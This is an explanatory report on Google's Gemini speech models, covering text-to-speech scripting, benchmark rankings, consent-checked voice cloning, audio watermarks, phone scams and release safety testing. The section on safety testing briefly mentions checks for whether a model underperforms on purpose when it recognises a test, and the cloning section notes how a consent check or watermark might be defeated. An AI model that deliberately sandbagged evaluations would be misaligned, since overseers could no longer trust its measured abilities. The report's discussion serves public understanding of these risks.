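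Developers can lower the risk by running voice activity detection first and sending the model only the parts that contain speech. Chirp 3 has a built-in filter that discards sound below a chosen loudness, but Google lists no such setting for 3.5 Transcribe. Like a model trained to stay quiet, any filter of this kind may also drop the words of a patient who speaks softly.

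## Text-to-speech and voice design

A text-to-speech model reads aloud a script supplied by a developer. Google released two such models on September 23, 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper, faster Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) introduced them as Google's most expressive audio models yet.

A Live model chooses its own words, while a TTS model should recite the script exactly. TTS therefore suits audiobooks, as well as recorded bank warnings whose exact wording a lawyer may have approved. The developer still controls who seems to be speaking and how they deliver each line.

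### Directing a short scene

Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the guide for developers, separates the words from the directions. Each line has a text, which the model reads word for word, and an optional style, which applies to the whole line. Tags in angle brackets mark a sound or a pause at one point in the text. In this scene, a girl and her grandfather are looking out at a dark garden:

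| Line | Speaker | Style | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ida | whispering, excited | `Grandpa, something's moving by the pond!` |
| 2 | Grandpa | slow and drowsy | `<yawn> It's the wind. <short pause> Go to bed.` |
| 3 | Ida | whispering, indignant | `The wind does NOT have feet.` |

The developer also picks a voice for each speaker. Ida could have the voice Leda, which Google describes as youthful, and Grandpa could have Algenib, described as gravelly.

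In line 1, "whispering" should replace Ida's normal voice with breath, and "excited" should make her speak faster. In line 2, the first tag should produce the sound of a yawn, not the spoken word. The drowsy style should draw out everything Grandpa says, and the pause should separate his explanation from his order. Ida is still whispering in line 3, but the capitals should make her stress "not".

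If Ida became frightened halfway through a line, the developer would have to split the line in two and give each half its own style. Google advises developers to leave age, gender and accent out of the style because those belong to the voice, so Grandpa's style shouldn't mention that he is old.

The model can also make one character react while the other is talking. The developer puts the reaction between vertical bars inside the other speaker's line. In Grandpa's line `It's the wind |it isn't| and it's very late.`, Ida should say "it isn't" while he keeps talking. Google says longer overlaps, such as two people singing "Happy Birthday", work best with Flash TTS.

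The tags cover human sounds such as chuckles and sneezes, but Google advises against using them for sound effects like applause. It also recommends trying a script without directions first, because most requests don't need any.

### What changed from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS

The previous model mixed directions and words together. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, April 2026) introduced audio tags, short directions that developers write into the script wherever the delivery should change. In a sample script from Google Cloud, tags in square brackets take the voice from relief to awe, alarm and panic as an explorer finds a crystal, admires it, notices that it is turning red and tells everyone to run.

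With the 3.8 models, the same passage needs four lines, each with its own style. This takes more work, but the model can no longer confuse the words with the directions. If a developer sends the old script to a new model unchanged, the model might read the direction "panic" aloud.

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS also accepted long descriptions of each character, called Audio Profiles, and Director's Notes on pace, tone and accent. Google now says that these long blocks are the most common cause of drift, where a voice gradually starts to sound like someone else. Telling the model not to change the voice makes drift worse. Developers using the 3.8 models should build the character into the voice itself and describe the style in only a few words.

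The number of languages has grown from more than 70 to 130 for Flash TTS and 101 for Flash-Lite, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*. Loupia (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8* that the number of voices has grown from 30 to more than 2,000.

### Choosing or designing a voice

Google's documents give sizes for the voice library ranging from hundreds of voices to thousands. On launch day, software developer Simon Willison built a small web tool for trying out the models. A screenshot in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026) shows that it loaded 2,089 voices. Developers can search the library by language, accent, gender, pitch, personality and use, such as news or audiobooks. The models' regional varieties include Quebec French and Scottish English, according to 杨's *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族*.

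If no voice in the library fits, the developer can describe one. For Grandpa, the description might be "a retired trawlerman in his seventies from Hull, hoarse and in no hurry". Google's software returns a sample recording and an identifier, which the developer includes in every request. Google has not explained how it turns the description into a voice. It says that it first trained the models to follow a reference recording, so a designed voice is probably a short synthetic recording that the model imitates each time. The models can also copy a real person's voice from a 30-second recording, with that person's consent.

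Google keeps a designed voice for one year and allows up to 200 custom voices per project. A publisher who commissions a sequel two years later could lose the narrator's voice and might not be able to recreate it from the same description.

Designed voices also don't work in two-speaker requests, which accept only ready-made voices. To use the trawlerman in the garden scene, the developer would have to generate each line separately, join the recordings and set the gaps between them. The developer could also no longer write Ida's interruptions into his lines.

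It's unclear whether both models can design voices. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* limits the feature to Flash TTS, but the developer guide lists it for both. Possibly Flash TTS creates the voice and either model can then use it.

Hume AI, a company that develops and tests voice software, has compared Google's voice design with two rivals'. Google DeepMind reports these scores, in which higher is better:

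| Model | Overall, English | Accents | Single voice qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 71.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 70.8 | 45.4 | 76.6 |
| Inworld Voice Design | 69.8 | 35.8 | 76.3 |

Google's overall lead is tiny. Its clear advantage is in accents, so it would be the best of the three at giving the trawlerman a Hull accent. The other two were slightly better at single qualities, which probably include hoarseness.

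### Long recordings

The 3.8 models can generate up to 64,000 audio tokens per request. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* gives a limit of 16,384 for the older model. Artificial Analysis' price estimate for that model makes it possible to convert tokens into minutes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, such estimates assume 825 characters of text per minute of speech, so a million characters take about 72,700 seconds to read. In August, Artificial Analysis estimated that this would cost $18.30, nearly all of it for audio tokens at $10 per million. That implies

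$$\frac{1{,}820{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{72{,}700 \text{ seconds}} \approx 25 \text{ tokens per second}.$$

At that rate, 16,384 tokens hold about 11 minutes of speech. If the 3.8 models use the same rate, 64,000 tokens hold about 43 minutes. The script has its own limit of about 8,000 tokens, usually around 32,000 English characters, or 39 minutes of reading aloud. A ten-hour audiobook would therefore need about 16 requests.

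The narrator has to sound the same in every recording. A fixed voice identifier helps, but small differences in pace or background sound could still be noticeable where two recordings meet. Google DeepMind says the new models are much steadier than 3.1 Flash TTS over long texts, but none of its published scores measures this separately.

### Flash TTS or Flash-Lite TTS?

Both models accept the same requests, so a developer can switch between them by changing the model name. Google recommends Flash TTS for acting, difficult pronunciations, regional dialects and long narration. It recommends Flash-Lite for large volumes of everyday speech and for voice agents built as cascades, where another model writes each reply.

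The choice between the two models may come down to which languages are needed. Flash-Lite doesn't support Swedish, Finnish, Thai or Swahili, although it does support Balinese and Kikuyu. Google doesn't list Ukrainian or Urdu for either model.

It's harder to see what the more expensive Flash TTS adds for a short English script. In Voice Arena, people choose between two recordings without knowing which models made them. Google DeepMind reports that Flash-Lite scored higher than Flash TTS there in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, but lower in Japanese, Arabic, Hindi and Mexican Spanish. In English, Flash-Lite had 1,087 points, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 had 1,068 and Flash TTS had 1,061.

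### How listening votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis runs a similar test. A listener hears two recordings of the same text and has to choose one. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names, shuffles the order and sets the recordings to the same loudness. Most ratings come from paid listeners. For English, these are native speakers living in the US or the UK.

In the Provider Voice Arena, each company's model speaks in up to eight of that company's own voices, so a model can win because people like its voices. In the separate Controlled Voice Arena, every model copies the same recorded speakers, which removes most of that advantage.

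To turn votes into ratings, Artificial Analysis uses a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each speech model a number $R$ and assumes that the chance of a listener choosing model A over model B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the votes most likely. It can rate two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other models. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model's rating at 1,000.

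In early August, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* gave Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS 1,212 points and ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 1,173. The gap is 39 points, so Google's expected share of wins was

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56.$$

Listeners would choose Google's model over the other 56% of the time. The ratings had margins of error of 13 and 12 points, so if those errors were independent, the true share was probably between 53% and 58%. Many people would struggle to tell which model was better, even though the two were seven places apart on the leaderboard.

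### Current standings

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS ranked near the top from the start. In April, The Decoder's *Google ships its most expressive Gemini 3.1 text-to-speech model yet* placed it just behind a model from Inworld, a company that sells voice software. By August it had passed that model and ranked third of 92 models.

Google was second in the Provider Voice Arena when it launched the 3.8 models in September. ElevenLabs has since released Eleven v4, which Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranked first in mid-November with 1,341 points. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus has also held first place since Eleven v4 came out.

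The leader in August had 1,229 points. If the scale has stayed the same, listeners would choose Eleven v4 over that model about 66% of the time.

Google also took first place at launch on Artificial Analysis' Pronunciation Robustness benchmark, which tests whether a model reads difficult text correctly. Every model reads the same sentences in one American voice. Some sentences contain words with two pronunciations, such as "wound", which can mean an injury or the past tense of "wind". Others contain shorthand such as "Chapter XVII", email addresses that the model must read exactly, or names such as Arkansas. At least three reviewers give nearly every recording a yes-or-no judgment, and the score is the share of "yes" judgments. A model with a dull voice could still score very well, so the benchmark is a useful complement to the arena.

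Askable Labs (2026), a research group that doesn't sell a speech model, compared 17 models in a test called VOICE-H. Each model read 100 emotional passages from real interviews, and the researchers collected 15,217 comparisons in English. Eleven v4 scored 1,109.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS scored 1,107.1. The uncertainty was more than ten times that gap, so the two were tied. Sonic 3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS weren't clearly behind them. In separate tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS came second in Spanish and fourth in French.

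The new Google model scored higher than the old one in all three languages, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Google's improvement since April in reading a short passage aloud may therefore be slight.

Raters complained about Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS's voice quality less often than about any other model's, but its weakness was timing. They criticized its hesitations 40 times, compared with 14 for Eleven v4 in almost the same number of recordings, and a French listener disliked its long stops at commas. These complaints cast doubt on Google's advice to write words such as "uh" and "hm" into the script to make the speech sound natural. In VOICE-H, across all the models, raters liked 38% of the hesitations they mentioned when the text contained such words and 40% when it didn't.

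### Hume AI's rankings and its ties to Google

Google's main evidence for the new models is that they came first and second on Hume AI's Overall Quality Index. Google DeepMind's table labels the overall score "Reliability x Expressiveness", which suggests that Hume multiplies two measurements. These are the results:

| Model | Overall | Human-like variation | Two speakers | Following one style tag |
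|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 0.920 | 4.58 | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 0.914 | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.840 | 3.40 | n/a | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 0.783 | 3.95 | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| ElevenLabs v3 Conversational | 0.769 | 4.97 | n/a | 3.97 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 0.740 | 4.22 | n/a | n/a |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 0.706 | 5.00 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
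| Inworld TTS-2 | 0.576 | 3.76 | n/a | 4.15 |

The 3.8 models improved on 3.1 Flash TTS mainly in two-speaker scenes and in varying their delivery as a person would. They were hardly better at following a single style tag, which 3.1 Flash TTS already did well. ElevenLabs v3 varied its delivery best, so its low overall score probably reflects poor reliability. In November, Google DeepMind was still comparing its models with v3, although Eleven v4 had been available since at least mid-October.

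Hume is not an independent judge of Google. Alan Cowen, who co-wrote Google's launch post, founded Hume in 2021 after leading a Google team that worked on emotion in computing, according to Aegis Ventures' *Dr. Alan Cowen, PhD*. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* relayed a Wired report that Google DeepMind had signed a licensing agreement with Hume and would hire Cowen and several of Hume's top engineers. Eight months later, Google was using Hume's rankings to promote models that Cowen had helped launch.

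There's no evidence that Hume favored Google, but engineers who had worked at Hume would know which qualities score well on its tests and could have aimed for them without cheating. VOICE-H supports ranking Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS among the best models, but doesn't support a lead as large as the one on Hume's index.

Hume itself has argued against relying on one overall score. In July, Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) described Hume's wider set of voice tests. After 785,000 ratings of synthetic speech, no system was in the top five for all eight groups of abilities. A model that reads booking codes perfectly may be poor at expressing emotion, and a developer who needs only one of these abilities can't see the difference from an average.

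### What listening votes miss

The passages in VOICE-H averaged 645 characters, or about 47 seconds of speech, so a narrator whose voice starts to drift after 20 minutes could still win every comparison. To test for drift, people would have to listen to long recordings, or at least to excerpts from the beginning and end, which takes far more time per vote.

Most of the languages Flash TTS supports have no votes. Artificial Analysis tests ten languages, VOICE-H tests three, and Google DeepMind published Voice Arena results for seven. All of these are widely spoken. For Kabyle or Dzongkha, which Flash TTS also supports, developers have only Google's claims and the judgment of any native speakers they can find.

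People also tend to choose speech that is pleasant to hear, which may not suit the script. In VOICE-H, eight of the models scored higher than the original recordings of real people, partly because the recordings had background noise and the speakers stumbled. A game designer who wants a tired, mumbling guard might find that the most popular model makes him sound too polished.

A vote between two recordings of a plain text can't show whether a model follows directions either. Even if the text came with directions, listeners who hadn't seen them could prefer a lively reading of line 2, where Grandpa should be half asleep. Hume's style test addresses this, but with only one tag at a time. The garden scene combines a style, a yawn, a pause and a second speaker, and a model that gets each of these right alone may still miss one in combination.

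Software could check how well models follow directions more cheaply than people can. *EmergentTTS-Eval* uses an AI model to judge how well other models express emotions, ask questions and pronounce foreign words and web addresses. But Hume found that AI judges agreed with trained listeners most about pronunciation and much less about performance. The AI judges sometimes seemed to infer the emotion from the script, so they could rate a flat reading of a sad line as sad.

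## Copied voices, watermarks and safety testing

The 3.8 text-to-speech models can copy a real person's voice, which Google calls voice replication. An audiobook publisher could use this to fix a misread sentence without having the narrator record it again. A fraudster might try to use it to impersonate someone's grandson.

### How Google copies a voice

Suppose the narrator is called Ruth. The process has four steps, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, and the developer guide:

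1. The publisher supplies a reference recording, 30 seconds of Ruth speaking.
2. Ruth records a spoken statement that she consents to the copying.
3. Google's software checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings. If the voices don't match, it doesn't create the copy.
4. The software returns an identifier for the new voice. The publisher includes it in later requests, along with the text to read.

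Google offers two ways to keep the copied voice. It can store the voice in the publisher's project and delete it after a year without use. Each use restarts the year, so one consent recording could cover speech the publisher generates a decade later. Alternatively, the publisher can keep a key that expires after seven days, which is long enough to fix a sentence and leaves less for anyone to misuse afterward.

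Google has not described how it compares the recordings. Speaker-matching software usually reduces each one to a vector that summarizes the voice and measures how closely the two vectors $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The voices match if $s$ is above a chosen threshold. A low threshold might let Ruth's sister give consent for her, while a high one might reject Ruth herself when she has a cold. Google hasn't published a threshold or an error rate.

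### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that the same voice appears in both recordings. Requiring a match stops the simplest kind of misuse, in which someone uploads a clip of a politician and then reads the consent statement in their own voice.

A consent recording doesn't prove who the speaker is or that she was speaking freely, and it could be synthetic. In March 2025, the American testing organization Consumer Reports found in *AI Voice Cloning* that four of six voice-copying services, including Speechify, had no effective check on consent. Someone could use such a service to generate a consent statement in Ruth's voice and submit it to Google. They would already have a copy of her voice, but they might want a better one.

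Speechify now requires the speaker to record a response to a challenge that works only once and expires quickly, which makes an old recording useless. A fraudster with a convincing copy of the voice that can say any sentence might still pass by responding quickly enough.

The check also doesn't cover how the voice is used after Google creates it. If Ruth agreed only to corrections and the publisher has her voice read a whole new book, the two recordings will still match. She would need a contract to prevent that, and she would probably have to ask the publisher to delete the voice, since it is in the publisher's project.

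Requiring a consent recording can also exclude people with a good reason to copy a voice. A man who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease, for example, may have hours of his voice on old family videos but be unable to record the consent statement.

### Where replication is unavailable

Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio, its browser-based developer tool, in Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and India. The full list comes from *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026), published by the French news site Actu Alt Plus. Keverenge's *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (2026) confirms all but Switzerland. A developer in Paris can still design a new voice from a written description. The developer guide also lists replication as available through Google's programming interface and mentions no regional limits, so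 it's unclear whether the block applies to the interface too.

Google gave no reason for the block, but privacy law explains most of the list. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over a reckless or deliberate one. Texas also requires consent, and its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Google in 2022, alleging that it collected voiceprints and facial data without consent. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and other privacy claims.

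European Union law restricts the use of biometric data to identify a person, and Britain and Switzerland have similar rules. According to ConductAtlas' *Audio Input Data Collection*, the European and Illinois laws are also relevant to the ordinary speech Google collects through its Gemini apps. Google still offers spoken conversation in those places, so recording speech can't be the only problem.

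The consent check may be part of it, because the check itself could create a legal risk. To decide whether two recordings contain the same speaker, software has to extract whatever distinguishes that speaker from other people, which is close to what these laws mean by a voiceprint. Ruth's spoken statement also may not count as the written consent that Illinois requires.

xAI's *Custom Voices* offers voice copying only in the United States and excludes Illinois, which fits this explanation. It doesn't exclude Texas, so companies evidently judge the risk differently.

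India fits less well, because its 2023 data protection law has no special category for biometric data. But its courts have protected performers. In 2024, the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies whose AI tools imitated his voice.

The EU's new transparency rules for AI are a weaker explanation for the block. Actu Alt Plus pointed out that they began to apply on August 2, less than two months before Google announced it. But the rules require companies to mark synthetic audio, which Google already does, and don't forbid copying a voice with consent.

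### From reading a script to holding a conversation

Gemini 4 Live added custom voice replication in December, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Someone whose voice is copied could ask to see a script before a text-to-speech model reads it, but a Live model can use the voice to answer a stranger's questions in words that nobody has written or approved. That person might therefore consent to scripted use but refuse live use.

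Developers could already build something similar as a cascade. In its text-to-speech guide, Google tells them to generate each reply separately and rely on the chosen voice, which may be a replicated one, to keep the speaker sounding the same throughout the conversation. Gemini 4 Live makes this simpler and probably faster. OpenAI also lets developers use copied voices in live conversation and, like Google, asks for a consent recording and a short sample.

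Google described its consent check and regional block when it launched the text-to-speech models. They may not apply to Gemini 4 Live in the same form.

### What SynthID and C2PA record

Google marks the output of its audio models with SynthID, an inaudible watermark in the sound itself, and with C2PA credentials, a signed record attached to the file. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that sets the standard.

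| | SynthID | C2PA credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Which audio has it | Everything from the Gemini Audio models | Replicated voices |
| What it records | Google's AI generated this sound | Which software made the file, and any later edits that software recorded |
| How to check | Upload the clip to the Gemini app and ask | Open the file in a Content Credentials checker |
| What can remove it | Heavy distortion of the sound | Converting the file, re-recording it, or sending it through an app that drops the record |

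When Google DeepMind introduced SynthID watermarking for its music generator Lyria, it explained that the software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The software adds the watermark to this picture and then turns the picture back into sound. Google DeepMind designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed.

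To add C2PA credentials, the software that makes a file computes a short code from its contents and signs the code with a secret key. If someone changes the audio afterward, the code no longer matches, and a checker reports the change. But anyone can remove the credentials. And when a developer streams speech from the 3.8 models, Google by default sends raw sound with no file header, which leaves nowhere to embed them.

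A positive result from either check is useful, but listeners can conclude very little from a negative one, because the clip could be a real recording, a copy made with another company's software, or Google's own output with a damaged watermark.

Independent researchers have mostly tested other audio watermarks, since outsiders can't examine SynthID freely. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods against a wide range of distortions and found none that withstood them all. Watermarks generally survive everyday handling, such as compression, better than deliberate attempts to remove them. These tests didn't include SynthID, but they are a reason not to treat any audio watermark as permanent.

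### A call from a grandson

A woman answers her phone and hears her grandson crying. He says he has been arrested and needs bail money before the end of the day.

C2PA credentials can't help someone who hears a copied voice over the phone, because the call transmits the sound but not the file that holds the credentials. A SynthID watermark might still be in the sound, but the phone doesn't check for one. The call might also damage the watermark, because a traditional phone line carries 8,000 sound samples a second, a third of what the models normally produce, and loses the higher frequencies. Google's text-to-speech models can produce speech directly in the two formats that phone networks use, but Google hasn't published how well its watermark survives in those formats.

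She could record the call and upload it to the Gemini app later, but by then she may have paid. If the caller used another company's software, the app would find no watermark, which could falsely reassure her.

People can't reliably detect a copied voice by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was an AI copy of the same voice, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single recording was real or synthetic, they recognized the synthetic ones only about 60% of the time. The copies were made with ElevenLabs, and the listeners weren't frightened or in a hurry.

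The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word for such calls. The woman can also hang up and ring her grandson's usual number. Both methods work no matter which company's software made the voice.

Nobody knows how much money fraudsters take with copied voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That total includes scams by email, by text message and by callers using their own voices, and it excludes unreported losses. Even a separate count of copied voices would depend on victims guessing whether a voice was copied, because people can mistake a crying stranger on a bad line for a grandson even when no AI is involved.

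In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior American officials in AI-generated voice messages since April. Neither the warning nor the loss figures link any of this fraud to Google's models. A fraudster would have little reason to choose a service that requires a matching consent recording when others require less.

### What Google tested before release

On safety, Google's model cards deal mainly with abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, rather than voice copying. The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for these abilities, called Tracked and Critical Capability Levels.

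The August card for Live Translate and the two transcription models reports no frontier test results for them. Google DeepMind instead compares them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable general models at the time, neither of which reached a threshold when tested. It says its assessments, which the card doesn't describe, found no meaningful new dangerous abilities in the audio models, and concludes that these models are also unlikely to reach a critical level. In the June version, Google DeepMind relied on a single comparison, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer.

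The argument is sound for knowledge of weapons or hacking. Gemini 3 Pro, the base of the 3.5 audio models, is an earlier model in the same family as 3.1 Pro. If 3.1 Pro can't give someone enough help to make a weapon, an older model adapted for translation probably can't either. Saying the instructions aloud doesn't make them more dangerous, and someone seeking such help would be unlikely to choose a transcription model.

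The argument is weaker for abilities that depend on the voice. Google's framework has included harmful manipulation since 2025, but because Gemini 3.1 Pro answers in text, tests of it can't show whether the same words are more persuasive when spoken in a warm, well-timed voice. This matters little for a transcription model but more for a Live model. Comparison with a text model can't measure the risk of voice copying either, because a scam call asking for bail money in a copied voice requires no expert knowledge.

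Gemini 4 Live would need a new comparison. Like Gemini 4 Live Translate, it builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, but according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, Google added abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Because of its older base, the model is less likely to have dangerous knowledge that 3.1 Pro lacks. But the added abilities make results from before Gemini 4 less relevant, to a degree that depends on what Google transferred.

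Google tests its leading general models in detail. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report on one of them, has chapters on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers testing by outside organizations and whether the model performed badly on purpose when it recognized a test. By comparison, the frontier section of the August audio card is two short paragraphs long.

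The audio models did go through more ordinary safety checks. The August card lists automated tests during training, tests by specialist teams, red teaming (attempts to provoke bad behavior) and a review before release. But it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how often the models failed or whether they improved. The March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card even for known limitations, although a model that talks can have faults that a base model that writes can't, such as interrupting the user.

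OpenAI has published more about the safety of its own spoken models, GPT-Live. It tested them with synthetic conversations written to provoke rare failures and with a second set based on real use, which included longer conversations and persistent attempts to get unsafe answers. On the synthetic set, GPT-Live did as well as or better than OpenAI's previous voice models in every category, though OpenAI warned that these results might not predict behavior in real use. The tests don't measure the safety of Google's models, but they show that a company can test for safety in speech and publish the scores.

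### Loneliness and reliance

A spoken chatbot could also harm people who know it's a machine, if they come to depend on it or see less of their friends. In the largest trial of this, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks.

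The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, practical ones or topics of their choice, which made nine groups of roughly 109 people each. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

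In the results published in March 2025, the voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than the text users. The advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice. Across the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialize less.

The researchers chose who got a voice, but because participants decided how long to talk, the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked more. It also can't show how participants would have felt after four weeks without a chatbot, because everyone used one. Most used it for only about five minutes a day, far less than someone who talks to an AI companion all evening.

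The trial tested OpenAI's models as they were in late 2024, and Google's current models take turns and vary their delivery much better than its models did a year ago. If a natural voice comforts people, the newer models might do more good than those in the trial, but they might also be harder to stop using. Google DeepMind lists "human-like spoken responses" among the benefits of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Learning how such responses affect a lonely person over several months would require a longer trial with Google's own models.

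## Access and prices for users and developers

Google chooses which Gemini Audio model runs in each of its own products, and it can replace that model without renaming the product. It moved Gemini Live users in the Gemini app to 3.8 Live Extended Thinking in the autumn and is moving them to Gemini 4 Live in December. Developers choose a model themselves and pay for every token it processes.

### Which product runs which model

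| Product | Model | Availability in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Gemini 4 Live | Rolling out since December 2 |
| Search Live | Gemini 4 Live | Rolling out since December 2 |
| Google Translate, Android and iOS | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Rolling out since December 2 |
| Google Meet, personal accounts | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Rolling out to Google AI subscribers |
| Google Meet, business accounts | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Coming later |
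| Samsung's smart glasses | Both Gemini 4 models | Due December 10, US and South Korean accounts only |
| Gmail, Keep | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Reported in September |
| Docs, Gboard, Vids, Gemini Notebook | Neither Gemini 4 model | No date announced |

McNeal reported most of the December entries. Google is introducing both models gradually, so two people with the same phone may have different models, and updating the app may not change which one they have. When Google added a live translation option to Gemini Live on Android in September, some phones got the redesigned screen first and the translation option later. Google was switching the feature on from its servers, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier* (2026).

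Search Live has the widest reach. In the spring, Droid Life reported that Google was extending it to all of the more than 200 countries with AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google Search. Search Live ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the time. Gemini 4 Live may reach some of those countries later than others.

In Meet, individuals who pay for a personal Google AI plan can get the new translation before large companies that use Workspace, Google's office software for organizations.

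The glasses have the tightest limit. *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that they work only with accounts from the United States and South Korea. If Google checks the account's country rather than the wearer's location, someone with an American account could use the glasses in Portugal, but someone with a Portuguese account couldn't use them even in the United States.

The Gemini app is getting voices with local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. Developers can choose from over 2,000 preset voices for the two Gemini 4 models.

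### Developer platforms

Google AI Studio runs in a browser, so a developer can talk to a model there before writing any code. The Gemini API lets the developer's own software send requests to the same models, and its Live API handles streams. Gemini 4 Live is also available in Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with AI agents.

Larger companies can use Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google's August price list describes it as the paid service plus optional extras, including dedicated support, stronger security and compliance features, volume discounts and provisioned throughput, which means computing capacity reserved in advance. A company might reserve capacity if its phone lines are busiest on one day of the year.

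The models are at different stages on these platforms:

| Model | Latest general status | Enterprise platform in September |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live, Gemini 4 Live Translate | Rolling out in AI Studio and the Gemini API | Not yet released |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Generally available | Generally available |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Generally available | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Generally available | Not listed |
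| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Available | Preview |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | Older model | Generally available |

Google DeepMind gave the general status of the three middle models in November. The enterprise column comes from Google Cloud's overview, which may be incomplete because it omits Extended Thinking, while Google Cloud's instructions for function calls cover it. The overview still recommends 2.5 Flash Native Audio alongside 3.8 Live, so a company whose phone agent runs on the older model doesn't have to switch yet.

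In September, developers still accessed 3.5 Live Translate through the Gemini API under a name ending in "preview", though a model's name can lag behind its status. Google restricts how many requests developers can send to preview models, which matters more for a call center than for someone testing an idea.

On September 15, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) presented the conversation and transcription models to developers together in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. Developers can send a finished recording to 3.5 Transcribe, or a script to a text-to-speech model, in an ordinary request, but a conversation with 3.8 Live needs a connection that stays open.

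### A call through the Live API

Suppose an airline lets customers talk to 3.8 Live from its phone app. The airline has an API key, a secret string that identifies its account to Google, and Google charges the account for every request sent with the key. If the airline put the key in the app, anyone who took the app apart could copy the key and run up the airline's bill.

The airline can avoid this with an ephemeral token, a temporary pass that Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Live API Development Skill*, a guide for developers, lists among the API's features. A call then goes like this:

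1. The customer taps the call button, and the app asks the airline's server for a token. The server uses the secret key to get one from Google and sends the phone only the token.
2. The app uses the token to open a WebSocket, a connection on which both sides can send data at any time. An ordinary web request ends after one reply.
3. The app's first message contains the settings, such as the model, the voice, the airline's instructions and the functions the model may call.
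4. The app streams sound from the microphone and plays the model's replies as they arrive.
5. If the customer interrupts, the app discards any sound it hasn't played.
6. Shortly before the server closes the connection, it sends a message named GoAway. The app opens a new connection and presents a resumption handle, an identifier for the saved conversation, so that the model continues with the same history.

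A thief who copied the token could use it only until it expired, while a stolen key would work until the airline noticed and replaced it. The airline could also protect the key by relaying all the sound through its own server, but the extra stop in each direction would add some delay.

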